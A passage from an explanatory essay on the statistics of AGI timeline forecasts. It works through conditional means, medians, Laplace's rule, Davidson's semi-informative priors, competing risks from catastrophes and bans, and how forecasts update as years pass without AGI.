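| Median | 2 years | 5 years | None |
| 75th percentile | 5 years | 30 years | None |
| 90th percentile | 30 years | None | None |
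| Conditional median | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Conditional 90th percentile | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Mode, dates only | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Most likely outcome, including "never" | 2 years | 2 years | Never |

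## How very late dates affect the conditional mean

### Moving the last 10%

People who see some chance of AGI "much later" rarely have a definite date in mind. Suppose the forecaster in the running example reconsiders the 10% probability placed on year 30 and changes nothing else.

| Where the last 10% goes | Conditional mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 7.2 years | 5 years |
| 100 years | 15.9 years | 5 years |
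| 1,000 years | 128 years | 5 years |
| 10,000 years | 1,253 years | 5 years |
| Never | 3.9 years | 5 years |

The 10% is one eighth of the 80% used to calculate the conditional mean, so each extra year of delay adds an eighth of a year to the mean, without limit. Once the forecaster changes "10,000 years" to "never", the 10% drops out of the calculation and the mean is 3.9 years, as it was with the 20-year cut-off. As the forecaster grows steadily more pessimistic about these scenarios, the conditional mean therefore rises past a thousand years and then falls below its starting point, while the median stays at five years throughout.

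It's hard to think of a practical decision that depends on whether AGI arrives in 10,000 years or never, yet the conditional mean depends on almost nothing else. Much smaller probabilities can do the same if the date is late enough. Moving just 0.1% from year 30 to year one million adds about 1,250 years, and few people could say whether they really believe in that 0.1%. (One respondent's extreme answer can distort a survey average in the same way.)

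### Certain to arrive, with an infinite mean

The conditional mean can also be infinite, even for someone who is sure that AGI will arrive. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, has this result. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and begins by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next year also fails is (N + 1) / (N + 2). If it does fail, N goes up by one, and the chance of another failure is (N + 2) / (N + 3). The chance of no success in the next m years is the product of these fractions:

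(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + m)/(N + m + 1) = (N + 1)/(N + m + 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. The product equals one half when m is N + 1, so the median wait is N + 1 years. It approaches zero as m grows, so success is eventually certain, π is zero, and the conditional mean equals the plain mean.

To find that mean, add up the probability of still waiting after 0 years, 1 year, 2 years and so on:

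(N + 1) × [1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + 1/(N + 3) + …]

The expression in brackets is the harmonic series without its first N terms. Its terms shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the mean is infinite.

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI before replacing it with a better method. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Counting from the end of 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop usually taken as the start of the field, gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule then gives an 80% chance (65/81) of another 16 years without AGI and a median wait of 65 years.

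The mean is infinite, but the capped average grows very slowly as the cap rises. If every wait longer than 100 years counts as 100, the average is 61 years. It rises to 182 years with a cap of 1,000 years, 627 with a cap of a million and 1,076 with a cap of a billion. If the rule were simulated a few thousand times without a cap, the average would be finite, but it would vary between sets of simulations depending on the longest waits in each.

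Davidson paraphrases the rule more briefly in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*: whatever has lasted X years will last another X years "on average". This is about right for the median but wrong for the mean. He also distrusts the reasoning because it ignores what we already know. For example, buildings usually stand for years, so nobody expects a month-old building to come down in another month.

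### Davidson's virtual successes

Applied to AGI, the rule ignores how hard ambitious research usually is. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson's remedy starts from another way of reading the rule. Laplace's forecaster behaves like someone who had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson calls these imaginary observations virtual successes and virtual failures, and lets their numbers vary. With α virtual successes, β virtual failures and n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

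α / (α + β + n)

Before any real trials this is α / (α + β), which he calls the first-trial probability. He put it at roughly 1 in 300 per year for AGI, based on the record of other ambitious fields and the rarity of transformative technologies. The number of virtual successes determines how much experience changes the forecast. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 and sees a hundred failures drops to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

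The same number determines whether the mean is finite. If p were known, the average wait would be 1/p years. Since p is unknown, the mean is the average of 1/p over everything the forecaster thinks p might be, and values of p close to zero make 1/p enormous. For this family of distributions the average works out, before any real failures, at

(α + β − 1) / (α − 1)

when α is above one, and is infinite otherwise. Real failures only add to β, so no number of them can turn an infinite mean into a finite one.

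With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the waits counted from 1956 are:

| Virtual successes | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 448 years | Infinite |
| 1 | 299 years | Infinite |
| 1.1 | 289 years | 3,290 years |
| 2 | 248 years | 599 years |
| 10 | 215 years | 333 years |

Lowering the number of virtual successes from 1.1 to 1 changes the median by only ten years but raises the mean from about three thousand years to infinity. No evidence about AGI is precise enough to distinguish between those two settings.

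Davidson preferred values of α from 0.5 to 1, so every version he favoured has an infinite mean. He chose this range mainly because the resulting effect of past failures seemed reasonable. He also gave some weight to the idea that p is more likely to lie between 0 and 1 in 10,000 than in the next interval of the same width. Within this family, that assumption about tiny probabilities requires α to be no more than one, which makes the mean infinite.

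Some of Davidson's distributions have very long tails. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and half a virtual success, there is a 12% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort and about a 1% chance that it takes more than 1.2 million. He had no strong intuitions about such figures and found them broadly acceptable. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, each trial after that takes longer than the last. The chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is then 41%, although AGI is still formally certain to arrive.

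He gave a separate initial weight to AGI being impossible, 10% in his central case. He also raised this weight to allow for a scenario in which AGI is possible but needs so many independent achievements that a century of work has almost no chance of success. That was sensible for estimating the chance of AGI by 2036, but it would have removed the very late scenarios that matter most to a conditional mean.

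Davidson's estimates, such as an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, are now out of date. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were and how fast they were improving, and most forecasters in 2026 rely heavily on both. The condition for a finite mean doesn't depend on his estimates, though.

### A 2026 model of an intelligence explosion

The same difficulty appears in a newer and quite different model of progress. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. Improvements arrive at random times, at a rate proportional to current capability raised to the power ε. If ε is above zero, each improvement brings the next one sooner on average, and capability is certain to become infinite within a finite time, which the paper calls an explosion. If ε is zero or below, an explosion never happens.

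When ε is known, the mean wait is finite. For example, it is 19 months if ε is 0.39, each improvement doubles capability and the initial doubling time is 4.5 months. But nobody knows ε, and the expected wait is roughly proportional to 1/ε when ε is small. Averaging 1/ε has the same problem as averaging 1/p. If the forecaster's probability density for ε doesn't vanish at zero, the mean wait is infinite, even if the average includes only cases where an explosion is certain.

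Li and colleagues illustrate this with a range of values for the returns to research taken from earlier work. The chance of an explosion is 74%, so π, in the terms used for AGI timelines, is 26%. If an explosion happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten. Further out, the chance of a longer wait halves each time the wait doubles, which makes the conditional mean infinite. The median is about 27 months when the scenarios without an explosion are included.

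This example clearly illustrates a strongly skewed distribution, but it is a poor model of an AGI timeline. The paper says that its numbers are not forecasts, and the event it models is infinite capability, which no real system could reach. The infinite mean also depends on using infinite capability as the event. In the smooth version of the model, each doubling of capability takes at most 4.5 months whenever ε is above zero, so a millionfold gain (about 20 doublings) takes at most 90 months. If AGI is some fixed level of capability, its conditional mean in this model is therefore finite.

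π, the probability of "never", is just as sensitive to the choice of event. Li and colleagues also prove that any fixed delay in deploying improvements, however short, prevents an explosion in the delayed versions of the model that they study, so π for an explosion jumps to 100%. Yet with a three-month delay and their central values, the logarithm of capability would eventually double about every six months, and capability would still pass any given level.

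### Why waiting doesn't separate "late" from "never"

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it. Suppose someone could watch thousands of worlds like ours for a hundred years and saw AGI arrive in 80% of them. In the other 20%, AGI might arrive in year 101, in year one million, or never. However the 20% is divided among those outcomes, the observations up to year 100 would be the same. Watching more worlds wouldn't help, and watching for longer would only move the problem to a later year. So π, the probability that AGI never arrives, isn't identifiable. The data show that it is at most 20% but give no minimum above zero.

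Medical researchers who use cure models have the same problem and need an extra assumption to handle it. They can assume a cut-off by which every uncured patient relapses, so that anyone still well after it is cured. Or they can assume that relapse times follow a particular family of curves, so that the early relapses determine the shape of the tail. The estimated share of cured patients then depends on the family, because a longer tail means that more of the patients who are still well are expected to relapse later. Curves with short and long tails may fit the observed years almost equally well.

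AGI has no known cut-off, and there is only a single case. Davidson calculated that someone who in 1956 put a 20% weight on AGI being impossible, and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 on it if it was possible, should have raised that weight only to 23% after 64 years without AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, the weight rises to 21%, and the odds that AGI is impossible would take 999 years of failure to double.

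Evidence about how AI systems work can shift these beliefs much faster than waiting can, but most of that evidence concerns the next few decades. A forecaster could learn a lot about AGI by 2040 without learning whether the remaining probability should go on the year 3000 or on "never".

### Repairs and what they cost

One way to keep the mean finite is to cut the distribution off at a horizon and count everything later as "never". *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* uses a 60-year cut-off in its economic model, which assumes that transformative AI requires an uncertain number of breakthroughs, with an unknown monthly chance of achieving each. That chance has the same type of distribution as Davidson's p, so the mean could again be infinite without the cut-off, which limits the conditional mean to at most 60 years.

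The cost is that the horizon then largely determines the answer. Laplace's rule after 64 failures shows by how much:

| Cut-off | Probability counted as "never" | Conditional mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 52% | 24 years | None |
| 100 years | 39% | 35 years | 65 years |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 129 years | 65 years |
| No cut-off | 0% | Infinite | 65 years |

The 60-year cut-off doesn't even leave a median date, because it moves more than half of the probability into "never". In the economic model, "never" already includes worlds in which someone builds AGI but it doesn't radically change the economy. The cut-off adds worlds in which transformative AI arrives in year 61 or later.

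A forecaster can avoid the relabelling by stating the condition, as in "24 years on average if AGI arrives within 60 years, and a 48% chance that it does". The arithmetic is the same, but this wording leaves open what happens after year 60, which seems clearly better than calling the remaining 52% "never".

The mean given arrival within a horizon can still fall when a forecaster comes to expect AGI later. In the running example with a 20-year horizon, this mean is 3.9 years. If the forecaster moves the 10% at year 10 to year 30, it falls to 1.74 / 0.6, or 2.9 years. The delay shows up only in the chance of arrival within 20 years, which drops from 70% to 60%. Someone who tracked the mean alone would think the forecaster now expected AGI sooner.

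A delay can't lower the restricted mean, because arrivals after the horizon and "never" both count as the horizon. With a 50-year horizon, the four dates in the running example contribute 5.74 years and the 20% for "never" contributes 10, for a total of 15.7 years. The next table repeats the change to the last 10% with this horizon.

| Where the last 10% goes | Conditional mean | Mean given arrival within 50 years | Restricted mean, 50-year horizon |
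|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 7.2 years | 7.2 years | 15.7 years |
| 1,000 years | 128 years | 3.9 years | 17.7 years |
| Never | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 17.7 years |

Both measures with a horizon have the same value whether the last 10% of the probability is at 1,000 years or at "never", but only the restricted mean rises when that 10% moves past the horizon.

Its drawback is that it mixes the chance of arrival with the date. Nearly two thirds of the 15.7 years is π multiplied by a chosen horizon. With a 100-year horizon, the same beliefs give 25.7 years. A reader given "15.7 years" without the horizon would probably mistake it for an expected date, and could not recover π or the timing from it.

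Readers can calculate the restricted mean if a forecast gives the horizon, the chance of arrival within it, and the mean given arrival in time. Here, it is 0.8 × 7.175 + 0.2 × 50 = 15.74.

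## How catastrophes, bans and slowdowns change the conditional mean

### A race between two events

A catastrophe or a permanent ban can prevent AGI only if it happens before AGI arrives. A forecaster who takes these risks seriously can think of the future as depending on which comes first, AGI or an event that permanently prevents it. The risk of such an event affects the likely dates of AGI as well as π, the probability of "never".

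The simplest version gives both events a constant hazard. Let λ be the hazard for AGI and μ the hazard for prevention. The probability that neither has happened by time t is e^(−λt) × e^(−μt), and AGI then arrives at rate λ. The density of arrival times is

f(t) = λ e^(−(λ + μ)t)

The area under this curve is the probability that AGI ever arrives:

P(AGI ever) = λ / (λ + μ)

Dividing the density by this probability leaves (λ + μ) e^(−(λ + μ)t), which is an exponential distribution with a hazard of λ + μ. Its mean is

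E[T | T is finite] = 1 / (λ + μ)

A higher μ therefore lowers the conditional mean, although it does not speed up research. Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, recommend a simulation method that makes this result less strange. They first draw the time of the first event, using the sum of the hazards, and then draw which event it was, with probabilities proportional to the hazards at that time. If both hazards are constant, the time of the first event is independent of which event it is, so the average wait is 1 / (λ + μ) whether AGI or prevention comes first.

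The median is the time at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. It equals ln[2λ / (λ − μ)] / (λ + μ), as long as μ is smaller than λ. The table keeps λ at 10% a year.

| Prevention hazard (μ) | Chance that AGI ever arrives | Conditional mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 100% | 10 years | 6.9 years |
| 2.5% a year | 80% | 8 years | 7.8 years |
| 5% a year | 67% | 6.7 years | 9.2 years |
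| 10% a year | 50% | 5 years | None |

As prevention becomes more likely, the conditional mean date for AGI gets earlier, while the median date gets later until there is none.

### Why prevention mostly removes late arrivals

A catastrophe or ban is more likely to stop an AGI project that would take thirty years to succeed than one that would take two, because there is more time for it to happen. The running example below adds a prevention hazard of 2.5% a year. It keeps the original 20% for "never", which could represent the chance that AGI is infeasible.

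| Arrival time without prevention | Original probability | Chance that prevention hasn't come first | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 42% | 95% | 40.0% |
| 5 years | 18% | 88% | 15.9% |
| 10 years | 10% | 78% | 7.8% |
| 30 years | 10% | 47% | 4.7% |

The probability of the 30-year date falls by more than half, and that of the two-year date falls by a twentieth. The chance that AGI ever arrives falls from 80% to 68%, and the conditional mean falls from 7.2 years to 5.5. The median stays at five years because the cumulative probability still passes 50% at that date.

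Constant hazards aren't necessary for this result. Let A be the time at which AGI would arrive if nothing prevented it, let B be the time of prevention, and suppose that A and B are independent. Let S(t) be the probability that prevention hasn't happened by time t, which can only fall or stay level as t increases. An AGI due at time A arrives with probability S(A), so

E[T | T is finite] = E[A × S(A)] / E[S(A)]

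This is an average of the possible dates that gives early ones at least as much extra weight as late ones. To prove that it can't exceed E[A], take two independent draws, A₁ and A₂, from the distribution of A. The later of the two never has the higher S, so

(A₁ − A₂) × (S(A₁) − S(A₂)) ≤ 0

Multiplying out and taking the expected value gives

2E[A × S(A)] − 2E[A] × E[S(A)] ≤ 0

and dividing by 2E[S(A)] gives E[A × S(A)] / E[S(A)] ≤ E[A]. The two sides are equal only if S has the same value at every possible arrival date, so that prevention has no chance of striking between the earliest and the latest. If AGI may also be infeasible, the proof applies to the scenarios in which it is feasible.

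Prevention can only remove arrivals, so it can't raise the probability that AGI has arrived by any given date. The median therefore moves later or stays where it is, even if A and B aren't independent.

Data collected early in an epidemic show a similar pattern. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, consider people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. A person whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in that group only if they died within about five days, so the group's average time from symptoms to death is too short. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, correcting early data from Wuhan for missing late cases raises the estimated mean incubation period from 3.5 to 4.7 days.

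The epidemiologists were right to correct their figure, because the slower cases did occur and were only missing from the data. But an AGI that a catastrophe prevents never arrives, so a conditional mean of 8 years is an accurate average of the arrivals that do happen, though it doesn't measure how fast research is moving.

An annual risk that AGI is permanently prevented can also make an infinite conditional mean finite, because it makes extremely late arrival dates much less likely. Laplace's rule after 64 years without AGI gives an infinite mean. Adding a 1% annual risk of permanent prevention reduces the conditional mean to about 40 years, and a 0.1% risk reduces it to roughly 120. This is a more natural fix than an arbitrary cut-off, but the mean then depends heavily on a small annual risk that nobody can estimate well.

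### Cases in which the conditional mean stays the same or rises

Unlike a catastrophe or a ban, infeasibility doesn't happen at a particular time. If a forecaster raises its probability without changing their view of when AGI would arrive if feasible, every arrival date loses the same fraction of its probability, so the conditional mean of the running example stays at 7.2 years. In practice, reasons to think AGI may be infeasible are often also reasons to think it would be very hard if feasible, and the forecaster should then move the dates later too.

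A temporary pause postpones arrivals without removing them. If a complete two-year pause began today, every arrival date in the running example would become two years later and the conditional mean would rise to 9.2 years. If the pause began in year three, it would not delay the arrivals in year two, and the mean would rise by only 0.95 years, to 8.1.

A pause can also affect π, since catastrophes remain possible while it lasts. With λ at 10% and μ at 2.5%, a five-year halt to all progress raises the conditional mean from 8 to 13 years and lowers the chance that AGI ever arrives from 80% to 71%. This assumes the pause doesn't change the risk of catastrophe.

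Most real proposals are for temporary slowdowns. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence to 2040, partly by slowing research. The group thinks people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it. If that is right, a successful slowdown would make the conditional mean later and leave π almost unchanged.

The delay a measure causes can differ greatly from the length of the measure itself. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay like this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A rule that companies must wait 60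 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research would have a larger effect, because it would apply to each new model. The project's median estimates are that such a rule, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

A permanent ban can also raise the conditional mean if fast progress triggers it. Suppose that in the running example, governments alarmed by rapid advances permanently prevent half of the two-year arrivals, and the other dates keep their original probabilities. The probability of arrival at two years falls from 42% to 21%, and the chance that AGI ever arrives falls to 59%. The conditional mean rises from 7.2 years to 5.32 / 0.59, or 9.0 years. The median rises from five years to thirty, since the cumulative probability is only 49% at year ten.

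The proof above doesn't apply here, because the time of prevention depends on how soon AGI would otherwise arrive. That dependence is plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI statement that AI may one day accelerate the development of frontier models so much that the world will need to pace it. The statement is about pacing, not a permanent ban, but the trigger, fast progress, is the same. A forecaster who expects both random catastrophes and bans that respond to fast progress needs to quantify both to tell which way the conditional mean will move.

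### "Given that AGI arrives" and "if nothing prevents it"

With λ at 10% and μ at 2.5%, the average arrival time is 8 years given that AGI arrives. If prevention were impossible, it would be 10 years. The phrase "if nothing prevents AGI" could describe either average. The 8-year average covers only the worlds where nothing prevents AGI first, which are exactly the worlds where it arrives. The 10-year average also includes the other worlds, but we have to imagine changing them so that AGI arrives there too.

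Statisticians who study competing risks, in which one event makes another impossible, have separate names for these ideas. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, use the example of men with prostate cancer, some of whom die of heart disease first. They distinguish the risk of dying of the cancer "without elimination of competing events" from the risk "under elimination of competing events", where nobody can die of anything else. The older names are crude risk and net risk. A third quantity is the probability that the event happens by a given time, given that it happens eventually. It equals the crude risk by that time divided by the crude risk's eventual total.

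| Question about AGI | Probability within 10 years | Mean arrival time |
|---|---|---|
| Will it have arrived, counting all scenarios? | 57% | Infinite |
| Will it have arrived, given that it ever arrives? | 71% | 8 years |
| Would it have arrived if prevention were impossible? | 63% | 10 years |

Conditioning on arrival makes AGI look closer than it would be even in a world with no obstacles. Anyone who wants to know how fast the technology is moving needs the last row, because the conditional mean is too short.

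Young and colleagues define the net risk as what would happen if we had "somehow" eliminated the competing events. For AGI, how they are eliminated matters a good deal. If the world avoids nuclear war by luck, AI research might continue as before, but if governments avoid it by cooperating closely, they might also regulate AI more tightly. Forecasters who assume no catastrophe don't usually specify which of these they mean, though the difference is probably small for the next few years.

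### Why outcomes can't reveal what would have happened

Across thousands of worlds with these hazards, AGI arrives in 80% after 8 years on average, and something prevents it in the other 20%, also after 8 years on average. To calculate the 10-year figure, we would need to know when AGI would have arrived in the worlds where it was prevented. If arrival and prevention times are independent, AGI would have taken another 10 years on average from the moment of prevention, because a constant hazard doesn't depend on how much time has passed. Those worlds therefore average 18 years, and the overall average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 18 = 10.

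Nobody observes the 18 years, though, and the observed outcomes could be the same if that number were 9 or 58. If prevention usually happened when AGI was one year away, the average without prevention would be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.2 years. If it usually happened when AGI was still 50 years away, the average would be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 58 = 18 years.

Tsiatis (1975) proved a general version of this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. For any set of observed outcomes, some model with independent event times reproduces them exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the times are independent. Infinitely many models with dependent times also fit the same outcomes.

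In Tsiatis's illustration, animals face two causes of death and would live ten units of time on average if they faced only the first. The causes are linked, so animals able to survive one for a long time tend to die early of the other. An analyst with perfect data who wrongly assumed the causes were independent would calculate that average as about 5.5 units under the weaker of two links Tsiatis considers, and 3.1 under the stronger.

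Observers can estimate the hazard of AGI in worlds where neither event has happened yet. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* separates this from a "what, if?" question about a world without the competing event. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on explanatory variables, such as patients' characteristics, make the distribution of the underlying times identifiable. But this requires many cases with different characteristics, and AGI is a single case.

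Some statisticians also object to the idea that each event has a hidden time. Allignol and colleagues mention a debate over whether a patient who has died of a heart attack could, even in principle, still die of something else later. It seems easier to make sense of the equivalent question for AGI, which is how much longer research would have taken if a war hadn't stopped it. Experts could at least form a view from the state of the research at the time, though they would still be relying on their judgement about the technology and not on the outcome.

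### Forecasts that assume nothing gets in the way

Several well-known forecasts are conditional on some kinds of disruption not happening. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled people at a machine intelligence conference in Oxford and received 35 responses. Their question about machines that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%.

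The condition excluded catastrophes but not a ban, and respondents could still answer "never". Two of them implied that such machines were impossible. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used a broader condition, "without major negative disruption", which later expert surveys kept.

To turn such answers into an ordinary forecast, a reader has to add a risk of catastrophe. Suppose a respondent gave all three median answers and also believed there was a 0.2% annual risk of a catastrophe that would permanently end research, independent of progress in AI. The chance of human-level machines by 2050 would fall from 50% to between 47% and 49%, and the chance by 2150 from 90% to between 77% and 86%. These are ranges because the three dates don't fix the probability curve exactly. The condition therefore matters a lot for the 90% date but hardly matters for near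 dates, unless the respondent thinks catastrophe is much more likely than that.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 excludes a more likely near-term event, a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In the same post, they argue that if this is coming in 2027, a pause or a substantial slowdown is incredibly urgent, so their forecast is conditional on the world not taking their advice.

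The project had not always been clear about this condition. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of them had explicitly assumed that there would be none. They decided that their forecasts would from then on describe progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which they think is more informative than guessing how much society will slow AI down. That is a reasonable choice, but a reader who compares the newer forecasts with older ones may be comparing forecasts made under different conditions.

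The condition also affects what the percentiles imply. In the August update, Lifland's 90th percentile for an AI that can replace a leading company's human software engineers was October 2070. A finite 90th percentile implies that π is at most 10%, but only in a world that develops AI as fast as it can. Lifland could consistently publish that date while thinking that a permanent ban is quite likely.

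Even "assuming no slowdown" has two readings when slowdowns respond to progress. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This example uses 50% and assumes that governments would impose a slowdown in half of the worlds where such AI would otherwise arrive before 2028, preventing its arrival by then, and in a tenth of the other worlds. The slowdown figures are invented.

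| | AI would arrive before 2028 if not slowed | AI would arrive later anyway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown happens | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| No slowdown | 25% | 45% | 70% |

The chance that this AI arrives before 2028 is 25%. In worlds without a slowdown, it is 25 / 70, or 36%. If nobody could slow AI down, it would be 50%. The August wording about technical feasibility suggests that the project's figure is of this last kind. Multiplying the 50% by the 70% chance of no slowdown gives 35%, which is higher than the correct 25% because slowdowns are more common in worlds where AI was about to arrive.

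### How comparing conditional means can mislead about policy

Suppose a government considers a treaty that would add a 5% annual hazard of a permanent ban on AGI and would otherwise leave research alone. The treaty would make AGI less likely to arrive by any given future date. But with λ at 10% and no other source of prevention, it would also lower the conditional mean from 10 years to 6.7 years. An adviser who compared only those two means would wrongly report that the treaty brings AGI forward by more than three years.

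| | No prevention | μ = 2.5% a year | μ = 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 10 years | 63% | 57% | 52% |
| AGI within 20 years | 86% | 73% | 63% |
| Conditional mean | 10 years | 8 years | 6.7 years |
| Mean if prevention were impossible | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Restricted mean, 50-year horizon | 9.9 years | 16.4 years | 21.1 years |

Young and colleagues distinguish a treatment's total effect from its direct effect. Suppose a drug does nothing to prostate cancer but causes fatal heart attacks. Its total effect is to reduce cancer deaths, because some patients die of heart disease first. That reduction is real, but it is no reason to prescribe the drug. The drug's direct effect on the cancer, with heart disease eliminated, is zero. Similarly, the treaty's total effect is to lower the chance of AGI within 10 or 20 years, but its direct effect on the pace of research is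 zero, so the mean stays at 10 years if prevention is impossible.

The change in the conditional mean measures neither effect, because it compares different sets of worlds. The average includes every world if there is no treaty, but only the two thirds in which AGI arrives before a ban if there is one. Young and colleagues make a similar criticism of comparing hazards between treated and untreated patients. A hazard counts only the patients who have survived so far, and the treatment may have affected which patients survived.

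A policy that slows research can lower the conditional mean, making AGI appear to arrive sooner. If a law reduced λ, the annual hazard of AGI, from 10% to 8% and added a 4% annual hazard of a permanent ban, the conditional mean would fall from 10 years to 1 / 0.12, or about 8.3 years, even though the chance of AGI within ten years would fall from 63% to 47%.

Policies that make the world safer can cause the opposite error. If the 2.5% prevention hazard came entirely from the risk of nuclear war and diplomats eliminated that risk, the conditional mean would rise from 8 years to 10. That would look like a delay, although the chance of AGI within ten years would have risen from 57% to 63%.

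## How the figures change as years pass without AGI

### Updating when AGI doesn't arrive

Suppose two years pass without AGI, and the forecaster in the running example learns nothing else. The year-two scenario, which had a 42% probability, is ruled out, and the remaining scenarios keep their relative odds. Those scenarios made up 58% of the original forecast, so the probability of "never" rises from 20% to 20/58, or about 34%.

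After t years without AGI, the general rule is

new π = π / P(T > t)

where P(T > t) is the probability the original forecast gave to AGI arriving after t or not at all. This can only fall or stay level as t grows, so π can only rise or stay level. The new conditional mean covers only the dates after t:

E[T | t < T < ∞] = (sum of s × P(T = s) over all finite s > t) / (P(T > t) − π)

Once year two has passed without AGI, the numerator is 0.90 + 1.00 + 3.00 = 4.90 and the denominator is 0.58 − 0.20 = 0.38. The conditional mean is then 12.9 years after the start, or 10.9 years after the update.

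| Latest date to pass without AGI | π | Median date | Conditional mean date | Conditional mean of the remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Year 5 | Year 7.2 | 7.2 years |
| Year 2 | 34% | Year 30 | Year 12.9 | 10.9 years |
| Year 5 | 50% | Year 30 | Year 20 | 15 years |
| Year 10 | 67% | None | Year 30 | 20 years |
| Year 30 | 100% | None | Undefined | Undefined |

Cancer registries publish a similar figure, the share of patients who will never die of their cancer. For Italian colorectal cancer patients aged 55 to 64 who were alive at the start of 2018, *Complete prevalence and indicators of cancer cure* puts this share at 68.5% for those diagnosed within the previous year and 75.6% for those diagnosed one to two years earlier.

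A year without AGI is informative only if the forecaster thought AGI might arrive that year. In the running example, π stays at 67% from year 10 until year 30 because the forecast gave AGI no chance of arriving in the years between. Someone who mistakes an expected lull for the end of progress will raise π too far. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 patients who would all eventually have the event, with a hazard that rose and fell in waves. When follow-up ended in the first lull, standard tests indicated a cured group, and a cure model estimated that 54–56% of patients would never have the event. When follow-up ended in the next lull, the estimate was about 25%, still above the true figure of zero.

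### Why the median can jump or disappear

After year two, the updated probabilities add up to 31% by year five and 48% by year ten. Because 48% is just short of half, the median is now year 30. If the original forecast had put one percentage point more on year ten and one less on "never", the median would have moved only to year ten. The 25-year jump in the median therefore doesn't mean that the forecaster's views have changed much.

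The median disappears once the updated probability that AGI never arrives exceeds 50%, which happens when P(T > t) falls below twice the original π. In the running example, that is when less than 40% of the original probability remains. If the curve is smooth, the median moves later at an increasing rate, without jumping, until it disappears. The median will eventually disappear for anyone who starts with π above zero, keeps the rest of the forecast fixed and learns only that AGI hasn't arrived.

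The conditional mean leaves out "never", so it stays finite as π grows, provided it was finite at the start and some possible date remains. That is convenient, but it can hide how much less likely AGI has become. In year 29 of the running example, the forecaster can truthfully say that AGI is one year away on average, if it arrives. They also think there is a two-thirds chance that it never will.

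### When π doesn't rise

The rule for updating π assumes that the forecaster learns only that AGI hasn't arrived. But people would normally notice a nuclear war or a permanent ban, so not seeing one is also evidence.

In the earlier constant-hazard race between AGI, at 10% a year, and prevention, at 2.5% a year, π is 20% and the conditional mean is 8 years. If neither event has happened after ten years, the hazards are unchanged, so π is still 20% and the conditional mean of the remaining wait is still 8 years.

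A second forecaster thinks nothing will prevent AGI but sees a 20% chance that it is infeasible. If it is feasible, its hazard is 12.5% a year. The two forecasts start with the same probability of AGI by any given date, but they diverge as years pass with neither AGI nor prevention.

| Years passed | π, prevention race | π, possible infeasibility | Median remaining wait, prevention race | Median remaining wait, possible infeasibility |
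|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 7.8 years | 7.8 years |
| 5 | 20% | 32% | 7.8 years | 10.6 years |
| 10 | 20% | 47% | 7.8 years | 22.0 years |
| 15 | 20% | 62% | 7.8 years | None |

The conditional mean of the remaining wait is 8 years in every row for both forecasters, so it doesn't reflect their disagreement. Each year without AGI makes infeasibility, but not future prevention, more likely. If the forecaster in the race had received no news for ten years and then learned only that AGI hadn't arrived, their π would also be 47%, because prevention might already have happened.

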